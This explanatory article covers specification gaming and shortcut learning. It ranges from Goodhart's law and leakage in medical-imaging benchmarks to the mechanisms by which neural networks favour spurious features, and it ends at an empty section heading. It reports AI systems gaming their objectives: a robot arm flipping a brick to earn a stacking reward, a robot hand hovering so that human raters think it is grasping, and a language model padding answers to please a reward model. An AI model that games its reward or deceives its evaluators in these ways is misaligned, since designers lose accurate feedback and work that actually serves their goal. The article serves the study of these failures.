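# Specification gaming through spurious features, and the role of domain knowledge in objectives

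## What is specification gaming, and what is a spurious feature?

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of a standard example, in which designers wanted a simulated robot arm to place a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. They rewarded the program controlling the arm for the height of the red brick's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the brick. Turning the brick over also raises its bottom face, and is much easier than picking it up and setting it down precisely on another, so the program learned to flip the brick.

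Popov, Heess and colleagues, who ran the experiment at the AI company DeepMind, mention the flip only briefly in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), as one of several surprises they met while designing rewards. They had used the wrong reference point on the brick to calculate the grasping reward. The reward scheme in their paper gives a reward when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, which they say is possible only if the arm is holding it. Whether that is true depends on which point of the brick the program measures.

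### True objectives and proxies

The true objective, G, is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. The proxy, M, is the measure that the system optimises instead. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats both as functions that score every option ω the system could choose, such as a plan or a setting of a neural network's weights, and defines the discrepancy between them as M(ω) − G(ω). When the arm lifts the red brick towards the blue one, M and G rise together and the discrepancy stays small. When the arm flips the brick instead, M is high but G has not changed, so the discrepancy is large.

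Designers use proxies because the true objective is often unusable as a score, sometimes because success is too rare. Popov and colleagues first rewarded the program only for a finished stack. When both bricks start on the table, random movements almost never stack them, so the reward was nearly always zero and the program never learned the full task. They then added partial rewards: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it, with 1 for stacking it. With these the program learned to grasp but got no further. It solved the task once the reward also rose smoothly as the gripper neared the first brick and as that brick neared the second. Rewarding only success did work in a later experiment, in which each trial began somewhere along the path of an already trained controller, so how rare success is depends partly on where the search starts.

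In other cases the true objective is impractical to check. A company cannot have an expert read every answer that a language model produces in training. The goal can also be too vague to measure directly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the example of being a good scientist, which institutions replace with the impact of someone's work, and then with a citation count. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) imagine a household robot whose owner wants everything put where it belongs. If the robot is rewarded for minimising visible clutter, it can earn the reward by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cupboards.

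Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish between what the designers want (the ideal specification), the objective they build in (the design specification), and the system's behaviour in use (the revealed specification). A gap between the first two can stay hidden until the system is deployed. It comes to matter mainly when a system fits a rule to fixed data or searches for a high score.

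### Fitting a rule to fixed data

In supervised learning, a program receives examples with the right answers attached, such as X-ray images with diagnoses, and adjusts a model until its outputs match those answers, which are called labels. A loss function L measures how wrong the model is on each example, and training lowers the average loss.

This procedure optimises a proxy from the start. The designers care about performance on all the cases the model will meet, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang write as G(ω) = −E[L(x, ω)], where E is the average over cases x from the real world. Nobody has all those cases, so training uses a sample S and maximises M(ω) = −(1/|S|) Σ L(x, ω), the same quantity averaged over the sample. A model can do well on M by memorising accidents of the sample, a failure called overfitting.

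The usual safeguard is a held-out test set, which is data that developers keep out of training and use only to measure performance. For yes-or-no predictions, they often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient with the disease, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the model scores every positive case above every negative one.

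An intended feature is an input property whose link to the label is the one the designers want the model to use. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the available data but would not once the model is in use, and a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a feature. If developers split one dataset at random into training and test sets, testing will reveal whether the model has memorised accidents of the training data, but a shortcut will still score well because the spurious feature is in both sets.

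Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon engineers built to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. They trained it on the résumés of people whom Amazon had hired in the past. After several months, they discovered that it gave lower ratings to résumés with wording typical of women, such as "women's" in "women's chess club captain". Past hiring was a doubtful proxy for the strength of a candidate. The tool also relied on gendered words, which helped to predict past hiring because that hiring favoured men, but were spurious as signs of who would do the job well.

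In some medical datasets, a patient's identification number predicts the diagnosis even though the number has no medical meaning. This is often due to leakage, which happens when the way people collect or prepare data adds information about the answer that would be missing or meaningless in use. A spurious feature can also be perfectly reliable in one data environment (a source or setting, such as a single hospital) and useless in the next. When an intended and a spurious feature fit the data equally well, which one the learner uses depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference among such rules.

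### Searching for a high score

The Lego program learned by reinforcement learning, without a dataset of right answers. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions in a task environment (a simulator, game or computer system), receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Evolutionary search is similar, but it works on designs instead of actions. A program generates many candidate designs, scores them with a fitness function, keeps the best and varies them.

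*Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018), a widely used catalogue, applies the term specification gaming to both methods, but only when the behaviour is clearly a hack rather than just a mediocre solution. Reward hacking is the narrower term for specification gaming by a system trained on or scored by a reward.

A classifier that has learned a shortcut can run for years without harm if the new data resemble the old. A search procedure, however, produces its own cases and keeps those with the highest scores, so if some easy action raises M without raising G, the search tends to find it. How readily it does so depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how hard the system pushes on the proxy, for example how many candidates it searches or how far it moves from its starting policy. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole in a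 slightly wrong objective, where a weaker one would miss it and settle for something closer to the intended behaviour. Objectives therefore need to be more accurate as algorithms improve.

Krakovna and colleagues also place the fault in the specification and not in the learning algorithm, which did what such algorithms are meant to do. The same capacity for finding unforeseen solutions produced Move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The move startled expert players and proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped brick on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to divide it. The flip counts as gaming because the designers wanted the bricks stacked.

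Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of this problem from across machine learning. From the cases involving large models trained on internet data, they conclude that these newer systems still have the problem, sometimes in a stronger form.

### When a learned predictor becomes the score

The two routes combine when a model fitted to data supplies the score that something else optimises. A common example is a reward model, which is trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs. Designers use reward models because a good result is often easier to recognise than to define. Whatever assigns the score is called the grader. It can be a reward model, a test suite, an ordinary program or a person.

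Suppose that people compare pairs of answers and usually prefer the longer one, because careful answers tend to be longer. A reward model that relies heavily on length will agree with most of their choices, including choices held out from its training. If a language model is then trained to score well on this reward model, it can raise its score by padding its answers, and as the padding grows, length stops correlating with quality. Length is a spurious feature that does little damage while the reward model only ranks existing answers, but much more once another system is trained to produce high-scoring ones.

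Errors in human judgements can create the same gap. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who watched it through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look to them as if it were grasping the object.

People exploit learned predictors too. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a statistician who fits a prediction formula to clean data. The people whose outcomes it will predict then alter their own features at a known cost. For example, a firm that wants a loan might manipulate the accounting ratios that a lender uses to predict default. The formula is then biased even though it was fitted to clean data. For some kinds of cost, Hennessy and Goodhart show how to get predictions that manipulation does not spoil. The statistician works out how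 people would respond to each candidate set of weights, then evaluates those weights on data altered in that way. This calculation requires information about the cost of manipulation, which clean data do not contain.

### Goodhart's law

The general observation behind these cases is named after one of those two writers, the economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that around 1970 his statistical work for the Bank found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held and variables such as interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for ending direct limits on lending, since interest rates alone should then be enough to control money growth. The limits ended in 1971, and banks began to compete for deposits by offering better rates. The broad measure of money grew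 far faster than the relationship implied, and the equation failed within a couple of years of being estimated. The equation for a narrower measure held up. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad, where the equation that failed most clearly was almost always the one for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

He turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In Goodhart (1975), *Problems of monetary management*, he wrote that any regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was drawing on a chapter by Keith Hoskin about accountability. She wrote in Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes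 a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was that the more everyone expects an upper-second-class result in examinations, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between quantities that an authority tries to use for control. Strathern's is about a single measure and applies to any target. Hers is also more absolute, since Goodhart wrote only that the regularity will "tend to" collapse. Writers on machine learning mostly use the law in Strathern's broader sense but keep Goodhart's qualification, saying that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The danger is proxy failure, where optimising the proxy stops improving the true objective or makes it worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between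 a goal and its proxy.

Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the original law concerns genuine regularities rather than spurious statistics, and that these regularities depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. He imagines a government that notices that births follow sales of wedding rings and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. The correlation has a real cause, because people buy rings to marry and many married couples have children. But couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying, so the policy fails. Machine learning uses "spurious" more loosely than Steele does, for any link that will not hold in use, whether it began as a coincidence or, like the link between rings and births, had a real cause that the intervention leaves untouched.

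### Domain knowledge

Knowing that a ring does not produce a child is an example of domain knowledge, which is what experts know about a subject independently of the training data. It can include causes, physical laws, units of measurement and the quirks of instruments. Designers can put domain knowledge into a system at several points, and the Lego task includes examples of three.

Popov and colleagues put some domain knowledge into a feature. Besides the positions of the arm and the bricks, they gave the program the distance and direction from the gripper to each brick, because people know from experience that this is what matters when picking something up. When they left this feature out, learning took roughly two to three times as many interactions with the simulator.

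Designers can also express domain knowledge as a constraint, a condition that any acceptable solution must meet. Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face, which rules out a flipped brick, and that its bottom face line up with the top face of the blue brick. They add that designers can easily overlook such a condition.

The staged rewards for reaching, grasping and stacking build domain knowledge into the objective by encoding the order in which a person would do the job. Without them, the program learned nothing useful when it started with both bricks on the table. But they also caused problems. Besides the flip, Popov and colleagues report a program that picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because letting go ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began.

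## How can an identifier stand in for the property being predicted?

A patient's file number can predict a diagnosis if people assigned the numbers in a way that correlates with who is ill. This happened in KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining competition in which Siemens Medical Solutions asked entrants to detect breast cancer from mammograms. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) explain how the patient numbers helped them win both tasks.

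### Patient numbers in KDD Cup 2008

Siemens released data on 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Each breast appeared in two views. Siemens software had picked out suspicious spots, called candidates, in the images and recorded each one's position and 117 numerical features. The organisers did not explain what the features were. Only 623 of the 102,294 candidates were cancerous.

When Perlich and colleagues plotted the candidates against the patient numbers, the patients fell into three groups:

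| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

The highest range of patient numbers could be divided again. All 18 of its cancer patients had numbers below 4,870,000, and only three healthy patients did. None of the other 1,023 patients in the range had cancer. The ranges also predicted cancer in the competition's test data.

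Perlich and colleagues guessed that the organisers had combined data from several institutions, such as a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and a treatment centre, where it is common. The organisers later said they had used data from different time periods to get more cancer cases. Either way, the number showed which batch a patient came from, and cancer rates differed greatly between batches.

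In the first task, entrants ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be cancerous. The organisers scored the rankings with a free-response ROC (FROC) curve, which plots the share of cancer patients found against the number of false alarms per image. A patient counts as found if the model flags at least one of her cancerous spots. The score was the area under the curve between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image, about as many as the organisers thought radiologists would be comfortable checking. A perfect score would be 0.1, because the range is 0.1 wide.

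The team tried a linear support vector machine (SVM), which classifies by a weighted sum of the features. On patients kept out of training, it scored 0.0834 without the patient number and 0.0882 with the number's range as an extra feature. The share of cancer patients it found at these false-alarm rates therefore rose from about 83% to 88%. Further changes, such as reordering the list so that more patients had a candidate near the top, brought the final entry to 0.0933 on the competition's test data. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009), a longer paper by the same team, reports that the runner-up scored 0.089. The winning margin was slightly smaller than the gain the team had measured from the patient number.

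The patient number mattered far more in the second task, which was to list as many certainly healthy patients as possible. A single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. Without the patient numbers, the team's models typically put a cancer patient among the first 200 or so, but with them the first appeared at around 1,100. The team submitted 1,020 patients, far more than the next-best entry, and called the leak "clearly essential" to this result. A clinic using the model would have ruled out cancer largely by patient number.

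### Why deleting the number would not have removed the leak

Perlich and colleagues suspected that deleting the patient number before training would not be enough, because batches of images can also differ in things like machine calibration or average brightness. A model could use any such differences to work out which batch an image came from.

To check, the team trained a logistic regression, another simple classifier, to predict a patient's number range from the 117 image features. They used only non-cancerous candidates, because cancer was much more common in some ranges than in others and the classifier could otherwise have identified the range just by detecting cancer. The classifier still identified the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865 and the highest, cancer-free range with an AUC of 0.75 (chance is 0.5).

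Perlich and colleagues concluded that any reasonable model could partly infer a patient's group from the images, and with it the group's cancer rate. All the competition scores were therefore probably inflated, including those of entrants who never looked at the patient number. The test does not show how much any particular model relied on this information. The groups may also have differed in medically relevant ways, such as age, which a model could legitimately use.

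The team also tried to use medical knowledge. The organisers had hinted that a cancerous lesion should nearly always be visible in both views of a breast. The team therefore paired candidates from the two views that lay at about the same distance from the nipple, which gave 29,139 pairs, and penalised the model for treating paired candidates differently. This version scored 0.0793, below the plain SVM's 0.0834.

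The comparison is loose because the team added the constraint to a logistic regression and did not report how that model scored without it. Distance from the nipple is also a crude way to match spots, because two different spots can be equally far from it. The result shows only that a meaningless number worked on this benchmark and the team's way of encoding the medical knowledge did not, so the knowledge itself could still be useful.

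### What counts as leakage

Perlich later co-wrote a general account of the problem, *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012). The paper counts information about the target as leaked if it "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Its remedy is a simple method for managing the data, followed by what it calls a learn-predict separation.

Rosset and colleagues had already described what such a separation requires when a model predicts the future. The model uses information x at time t(x) to predict an outcome y that is settled only later, at t(x) + Δt. Each training example consists of information xᵢ and a known outcome yᵢ. To avoid leakage, everything in xᵢ must have been observed by t(xᵢ), and nothing that happened afterwards, including yᵢ itself, may have altered it.

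Models trained on medical records often break this rule. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, mentions a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it, and a sepsis prediction tool from the health-records company Epic that used antibiotics as a feature. Doctors usually prescribe these drugs once they suspect the condition, so the predictions were partly based on the doctors' own conclusions.

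The rule can be hard to follow because people keep updating databases. Rosset and colleagues describe a project at IBM to predict which companies would buy its products. The team wanted to use text from the companies' websites, but could only get the current versions. Some sites mentioned WebSphere, an IBM product, because the companies had already bought it. The team removed the obvious words by hand, but could not rule out subtler traces of the purchases.

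Whether a feature leaks also depends on how people will use the model. Rosset and colleagues argue that even the patient number could be legitimate. If patients ended up in a number range because they had cancer, using the range is leakage. But if the ranges corresponded to regions with different cancer rates, and doctors would use the model in those same regions, the range would be fair evidence, though recording the region directly would be better. The 2026 guide *Model validation in machine learning* likewise defines leakage by the time of prediction, the target population and the intended use.

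No statistic computed from the data can settle these questions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) say in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* that judging whether a feature is legitimate takes domain knowledge and can depend heavily on the problem.

### How leaks go unnoticed

Perlich and colleagues looked for patterns in the patient ID numbers and used them deliberately. Rosset and colleagues think it is much more common for a model to exploit a leak without its builders knowing. They give an example from another competition they won in 2008, on predicting pneumonia that patients caught in hospital.

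The organisers of that competition deleted the diagnosis codes for pneumonia from the hospital records to hide the answer. This left patients whose only recorded condition was pneumonia with no diagnosis codes. In the test data, any record marked as medical but with no diagnosis codes was certain to be a pneumonia case. A model that used the number of codes as a feature could learn this without anyone intending it to.

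One of the team's models had an AUC of 0.80 when it treated the number of codes as an ordinary quantity. When the team treated each count as a separate category, so that zero codes could have its own weight, the AUC rose to 0.88. Rosset and colleagues say that such a large gain from such a small change should make a modeller suspicious. They also recommend exploring the data with few preconceptions, asking in advance what score would be reasonable, and trying the model early in the setting where people will use it.

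Testing on held-out data does not help, because those data contain the same leak. Perlich makes this point in a Data Skeptic podcast interview, *Predictive Models on Random Data*, and recalls that her team noticed the effect of the patient number "quite accidentally".

Leakage is common in published research. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan first found 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and that by mid-2024 their running survey listed 648 papers in 30 fields. The harm varies widely. In the same paper's experiments on 2,047 datasets, some kinds of leakage raised the AUC by less than 0.005, while letting a model memorise cases that reappear in the test set could raise it by more than 0.07.

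### Hospitals and scanners

Researchers found similar problems as they moved from prepared features to neural networks that take in whole images. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) reviews some of this history. In 2018, Zech and colleagues reported that a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays generalised unevenly.

Badgeley and colleagues' 2019 study of hip fractures came closer to showing why this can happen. A model could identify the type of scanner from the X-ray image alone with an AUC of 1.00. The researchers then tested fracture prediction on cases in which fracture risk was balanced across patient characteristics and hospital processes, so that knowing these no longer helped, and performance fell to chance. This indicated that the fracture model had depended on such information, whereas Perlich and colleagues had shown only that the source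 of an image could be recovered.

*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by DeGrave and colleagues showing that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on markers specific to particular hospitals. It also cites a 2021 study by Howard and colleagues, who could identify, with an AUC of up to 0.998, which institution had supplied a slide of stained tissue.

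### Testing a dataset before training on it

A balanced test set takes detailed records and a trained model. Toufah and colleagues propose a cheaper check that people can run before training the model they care about. They applied it to six public mammography datasets. They work for a company that develops mammography software, and two of them have applied for a patent on checking input data. The check works as follows:

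1. Choose an input that should say nothing about the disease. The simplest version uses the width, height, total pixel count and aspect ratio of each image, which a program can read from the start of the file (the header) without looking at the picture.
2. Decide in advance what score will stop the study. Toufah and colleagues chose an AUC of 0.60.
3. Split the data into training and test sets, keeping all of a patient's images on the same side.
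4. Train a standard classifier to predict the diagnosis from the chosen input alone. They left it at its default settings so that nobody could say they had tuned it to produce a failure.
5. Measure its AUC on the test set. A result near 0.50 is what one would expect. If the result is above the threshold, find out why before going further.

They repeated this with other inputs, including simple measures of image texture and the part of the dataset a patient came from. They also tried age, but never stopped a study because of it, even though age alone gave an AUC of 0.68 in one dataset, higher than some of the results they counted as failures. Age really is associated with breast cancer among the patients in that dataset, so they treated the link as a fact about the population, a judgment they could not have made from the AUC alone.

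The clearest failure was in KAU-BCMD, a Saudi dataset whose labels are radiologists' ratings of how suspicious a mammogram looks. In Toufah and colleagues' copy, image dimensions alone separated suspicious from normal images with an AUC of 1.0000. Most normal images were 2,816 by 3,584 pixels, the suspicious ones were under 600 pixels on each side, and no size occurred in both classes. Someone may have exported or cropped the two classes separately, but Toufah and colleagues did not see how the files were made. A public copy gave an average AUC of 0.979.

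Developers normally resize all images to the same dimensions before training, but this does not always remove the clue. When Toufah and colleagues did it, four simple texture measures still predicted the label with an AUC of about 0.86 in their copy of the data and 0.85 in the public one. A large image that has been shrunk can still differ in texture from one that was small to begin with. As with the patient number in KDD Cup 2008, removing the visible clue left traces of it in the images.

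### Why passing such a test proves little

The Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD) has two parts. About 51% of the labelled breasts in the first part had cancer, compared with 98% in the second, so knowing the part was enough to predict cancer with an AUC of 0.7753. Toufah and colleagues found this after the full dataset failed the texture test. They adopted the first part alone as their corrected dataset after it passed both the dimension test (0.5000) and the texture test (0.5810).

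Toufah and colleagues later added an unplanned test, using only the serial number in each patient's identifier. It predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.9926. The patients were listed in long runs with the same diagnosis. When they divided the list into ten equal parts, three consecutive parts contained no cancers, and nearly every case in the last two was cancer.

A network given only the images has no direct access to the serial number. It could still use the number indirectly if the images changed in some way along the list, for instance because staff had scanned different parts of the list at different times. Toufah and colleagues did not test for this. One way to do so would be an experiment like that of Perlich and colleagues, who predicted the number range from non-cancerous candidates.

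These checks can find only the leaks that someone thought to look for, and some datasets are certain to pass a given check. Every image in CMMD has the same dimensions, for example, so the dimension test had to give exactly 0.5. A stronger classifier might also find a pattern that the default one missed. Three of the six datasets passed every test that Toufah and colleagues ran on them, but they ran only the dimension test on two of these and only two tests on the third, a set of simulated images.

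A dataset's failure also needs interpretation. In CBIS-DDSM, a dataset of digitised film, image dimensions gave an average AUC of 0.654 over 20 random splits. On the official splits of its two halves, the AUCs were 0.588 and 0.563, both below the threshold, and Toufah and colleagues decided to judge by the average only after seeing the results. In cropped film, image size may also partly reflect breast size. Even a clear failure doesn't show how much a diagnostic model would exploit the leak, which Toufah and colleagues did not measure.

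How the data are split can matter just as much. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, ran a similar test on a set of children's chest X-rays. When they split the training images into parts and tested on each part in turn, properties of the files predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly (0.992, where 0.5 is chance). On the official test set, the same method scored 0.496, so the shortcut did not carry over from the training images.

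### The same patients in training and testing

Vangala and colleagues found that, in the most widely used public dataset for classifying brain tumours, file properties such as size and compression settings distinguished scans with a tumour from scans without one with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.959. ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 0.967. Most of the scans with tumours came from a different source than the scans without, so a classifier could do nearly as well by recognising the source as by recognising a tumour. ResNet-50 was not given the file properties, so this doesn't prove that it used the source, but its high score cannot show that it learned what tumours look like.

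The same dataset also has patients who appear in both the training and test sets. Its tumour scans come largely from an earlier collection of 3,064 image slices from only 233 people. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 of the 1,600 test images back to that collection, and for 192 of them (95.5%) the training set contained another slice from the same patient. Of all test images, 28.8% had a near-identical copy in the training set.

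When Vangala and colleagues removed the copies from the test set, the average balanced accuracy of nine networks rose slightly, by 0.009, although one would expect the copies to have inflated the scores. The networks had apparently not been relying on memorised images. A developer who removes duplicates and sees a stable score may wrongly conclude that the benchmark is sound, even though the overlap in patients and the difference between sources remain.

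Having the same patients in the training and test data does raise scores in some cases. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) studied images of blood cells from people with and without leukaemia. Splitting the data at random by image, instead of by patient, inflated the AUC by about 0.04.

Newer systems often start from an encoder, a large pretrained model that turns each image into a list of numbers for other models to use. Zhang and colleagues tested two encoders for pathology slides, CONCH and TITAN. A linear classifier trained on the encoders' output identified the right patient 14.0% of the time for CONCH and 20.3% for TITAN, 45 and 65 times the rate expected by chance. It identified the institution that supplied the tissue with AUCs of 0.955 and 0.980. Developers usually leave the encoder unchanged when they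 build a question-answering system on top of it, so the later parts can learn to give this information less weight but cannot remove it from their input.

Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, found something similar in chest X-ray models, using each image's storage folder as a rough stand-in for its source. The methods that removed most of this information also made the models less accurate.

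Zhang and colleagues also compared the training data of several pathology systems with the benchmarks used to test them. Most of the data in both came from one public repository, The Cancer Genome Atlas. One training set included 92.3% of the patients in one benchmark and all of those in another. When they tested a published system on the first benchmark, it scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher on patients from its training data than on new patients.

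The size of that gap is uncertain. The largest difference, 71.8% against 64.3%, is based on only 14 results for new patients, and one more correct answer there would have almost eliminated it. The four groups that Zhang and colleagues compared also overlap, so the agreement among the groups is weaker evidence than it looks.

Splitting a dataset by patient does not prevent the same hospitals from appearing in both the training and test sets. The WSI-VQA benchmark was split by patient, but Zhang and colleagues found that every institution in its test set had also supplied training data. A system could therefore do well by recognising a laboratory's stains and scanners. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing on patients from institutions that none of the major training sets include.

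## Why do learning systems prefer the easier feature?

Mammograms can contain both signs of tumours and traces of the image's source, so a network trained on them could learn to use either. Sometimes a network relies on the traces because they predict the training labels better. But networks also rely on shortcuts when the intended feature predicts the labels better, and researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain this.

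The explanations depend on how a neural network learns. A network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function, which lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples at each step.

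### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to fit their data with simple rules. Researchers usually count it as a strength, because a simple rule is less likely to have memorised chance patterns in the sample. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also do harm. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A linear feature, which is high for one class and low for the other, needs one piece, while a 7-slab feature, where the two classes alternate in seven bands along a line, needs six.

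Their first dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the slab features together did not change it. When the team removed the linear feature, the same networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and classified perfectly, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

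Shah and colleagues then weakened the linear feature so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, while the 7-slab features still predicted all of them. The networks used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on held-out data. Networks trained without that feature scored 100%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and other training settings did not help.

The team found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

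These datasets are artificial, but *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in real images where texture matters more than shape, such as fabrics and ground surfaces. The networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest-frequency components of the images, which are gradual changes such as shading, rather than fine detail. When the researchers removed those few frequencies from the training and test images and trained new networks, accuracy rose by up to 10%, and by up to 40% on test images with artificial fog. Removing information cannot help a learner that already makes the best use of it, so the original networks had been neglecting better features. The gain was only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of animals and vehicles.

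### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature can prevent a network from learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for one case of this, where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) generalized the idea in *Gradient Starvation*.

Classification networks usually minimise the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the network's output multiplied by the correct label. A large positive margin means the network's prediction is correct and confident. The strength of the error signal from each example is 1/(1 + e^m). At the start of training, m is about 0 and the signal is 0.5. Once a shortcut has raised m to 5, the signal is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. The example then contributes almost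 nothing to learning the intended feature, even though it still contains that feature.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network that has learned to follow the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so nothing in its training pushes it to learn chess. In their view, the problem is that the network stops learning, and the arrows do no harm in themselves.

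"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" proves that starvation occurs in a simplified network with two overlapping features: strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs so that confident predictions based on the stronger feature don't eliminate the error signal needed to learn the weaker one.

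A test of spectral decoupling used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a shortcut. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%, not far below the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The network trained with the spectral decoupling penalty had still learned colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh them.

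Shape could predict only 75% of the labels, because some were deliberately wrong, so it was not a better feature that lost out. All the methods were also tuned on the test conditions. In a second test, on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, very few of the blond people were men. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 40% to 83%, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

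LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a shortcut can suppress the learning of a rule that always predicts the label. They did so without the simplifications to the network that Pezeshki and colleagues had made. In their setup, each input is a list of values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, so neither value alone helps predict the label. The third value is the shortcut, which nearly always matches the label, and the rest are random.

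LaBonte and Muthukumar trained a two-layer ReLU network on roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. The weights on the shortcut grew exponentially. The network soon had large margins on most examples, which suppressed its learning of XOR. As the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong.

The proof requires the shortcut's error rate to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. If the error rate stays fixed, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR too, in a separate group of units, but does not forget the shortcut.

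### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is the probability that it gives the right label when used alone. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Simplicity makes a feature more available, but size and repetition matter too.

To vary availability and predictiveness independently, Hermann and colleagues generated examples from two hidden values, an intended one and a shortcut, and mixed both into an input of 100 numbers. Multiplying the shortcut by a larger factor before mixing made it more available but no more predictive. Because the two values were correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. They therefore defined shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal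 classifier's reliance on it.

When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. If it was sufficiently more available, they favoured it even when it was less predictive than the other. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more.

The team found the same effect in images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colours predicted the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. This may explain why networks often use the background of a photograph, which tends to fill more of the image than the object. In Waterbirds, a set of photographs where water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land, removing patches or colour from the background made networks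 better at recognising birds in the wrong habitat.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide two-layer ReLU networks. Let a be a feature's scale in the input and μ a number that rises with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger aμ, so greater availability can make up for lower predictivity. They proved that linear networks have no availability bias. Both results assume that the examples within each class are tightly clustered.

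### Shortcuts as the directions learned fastest

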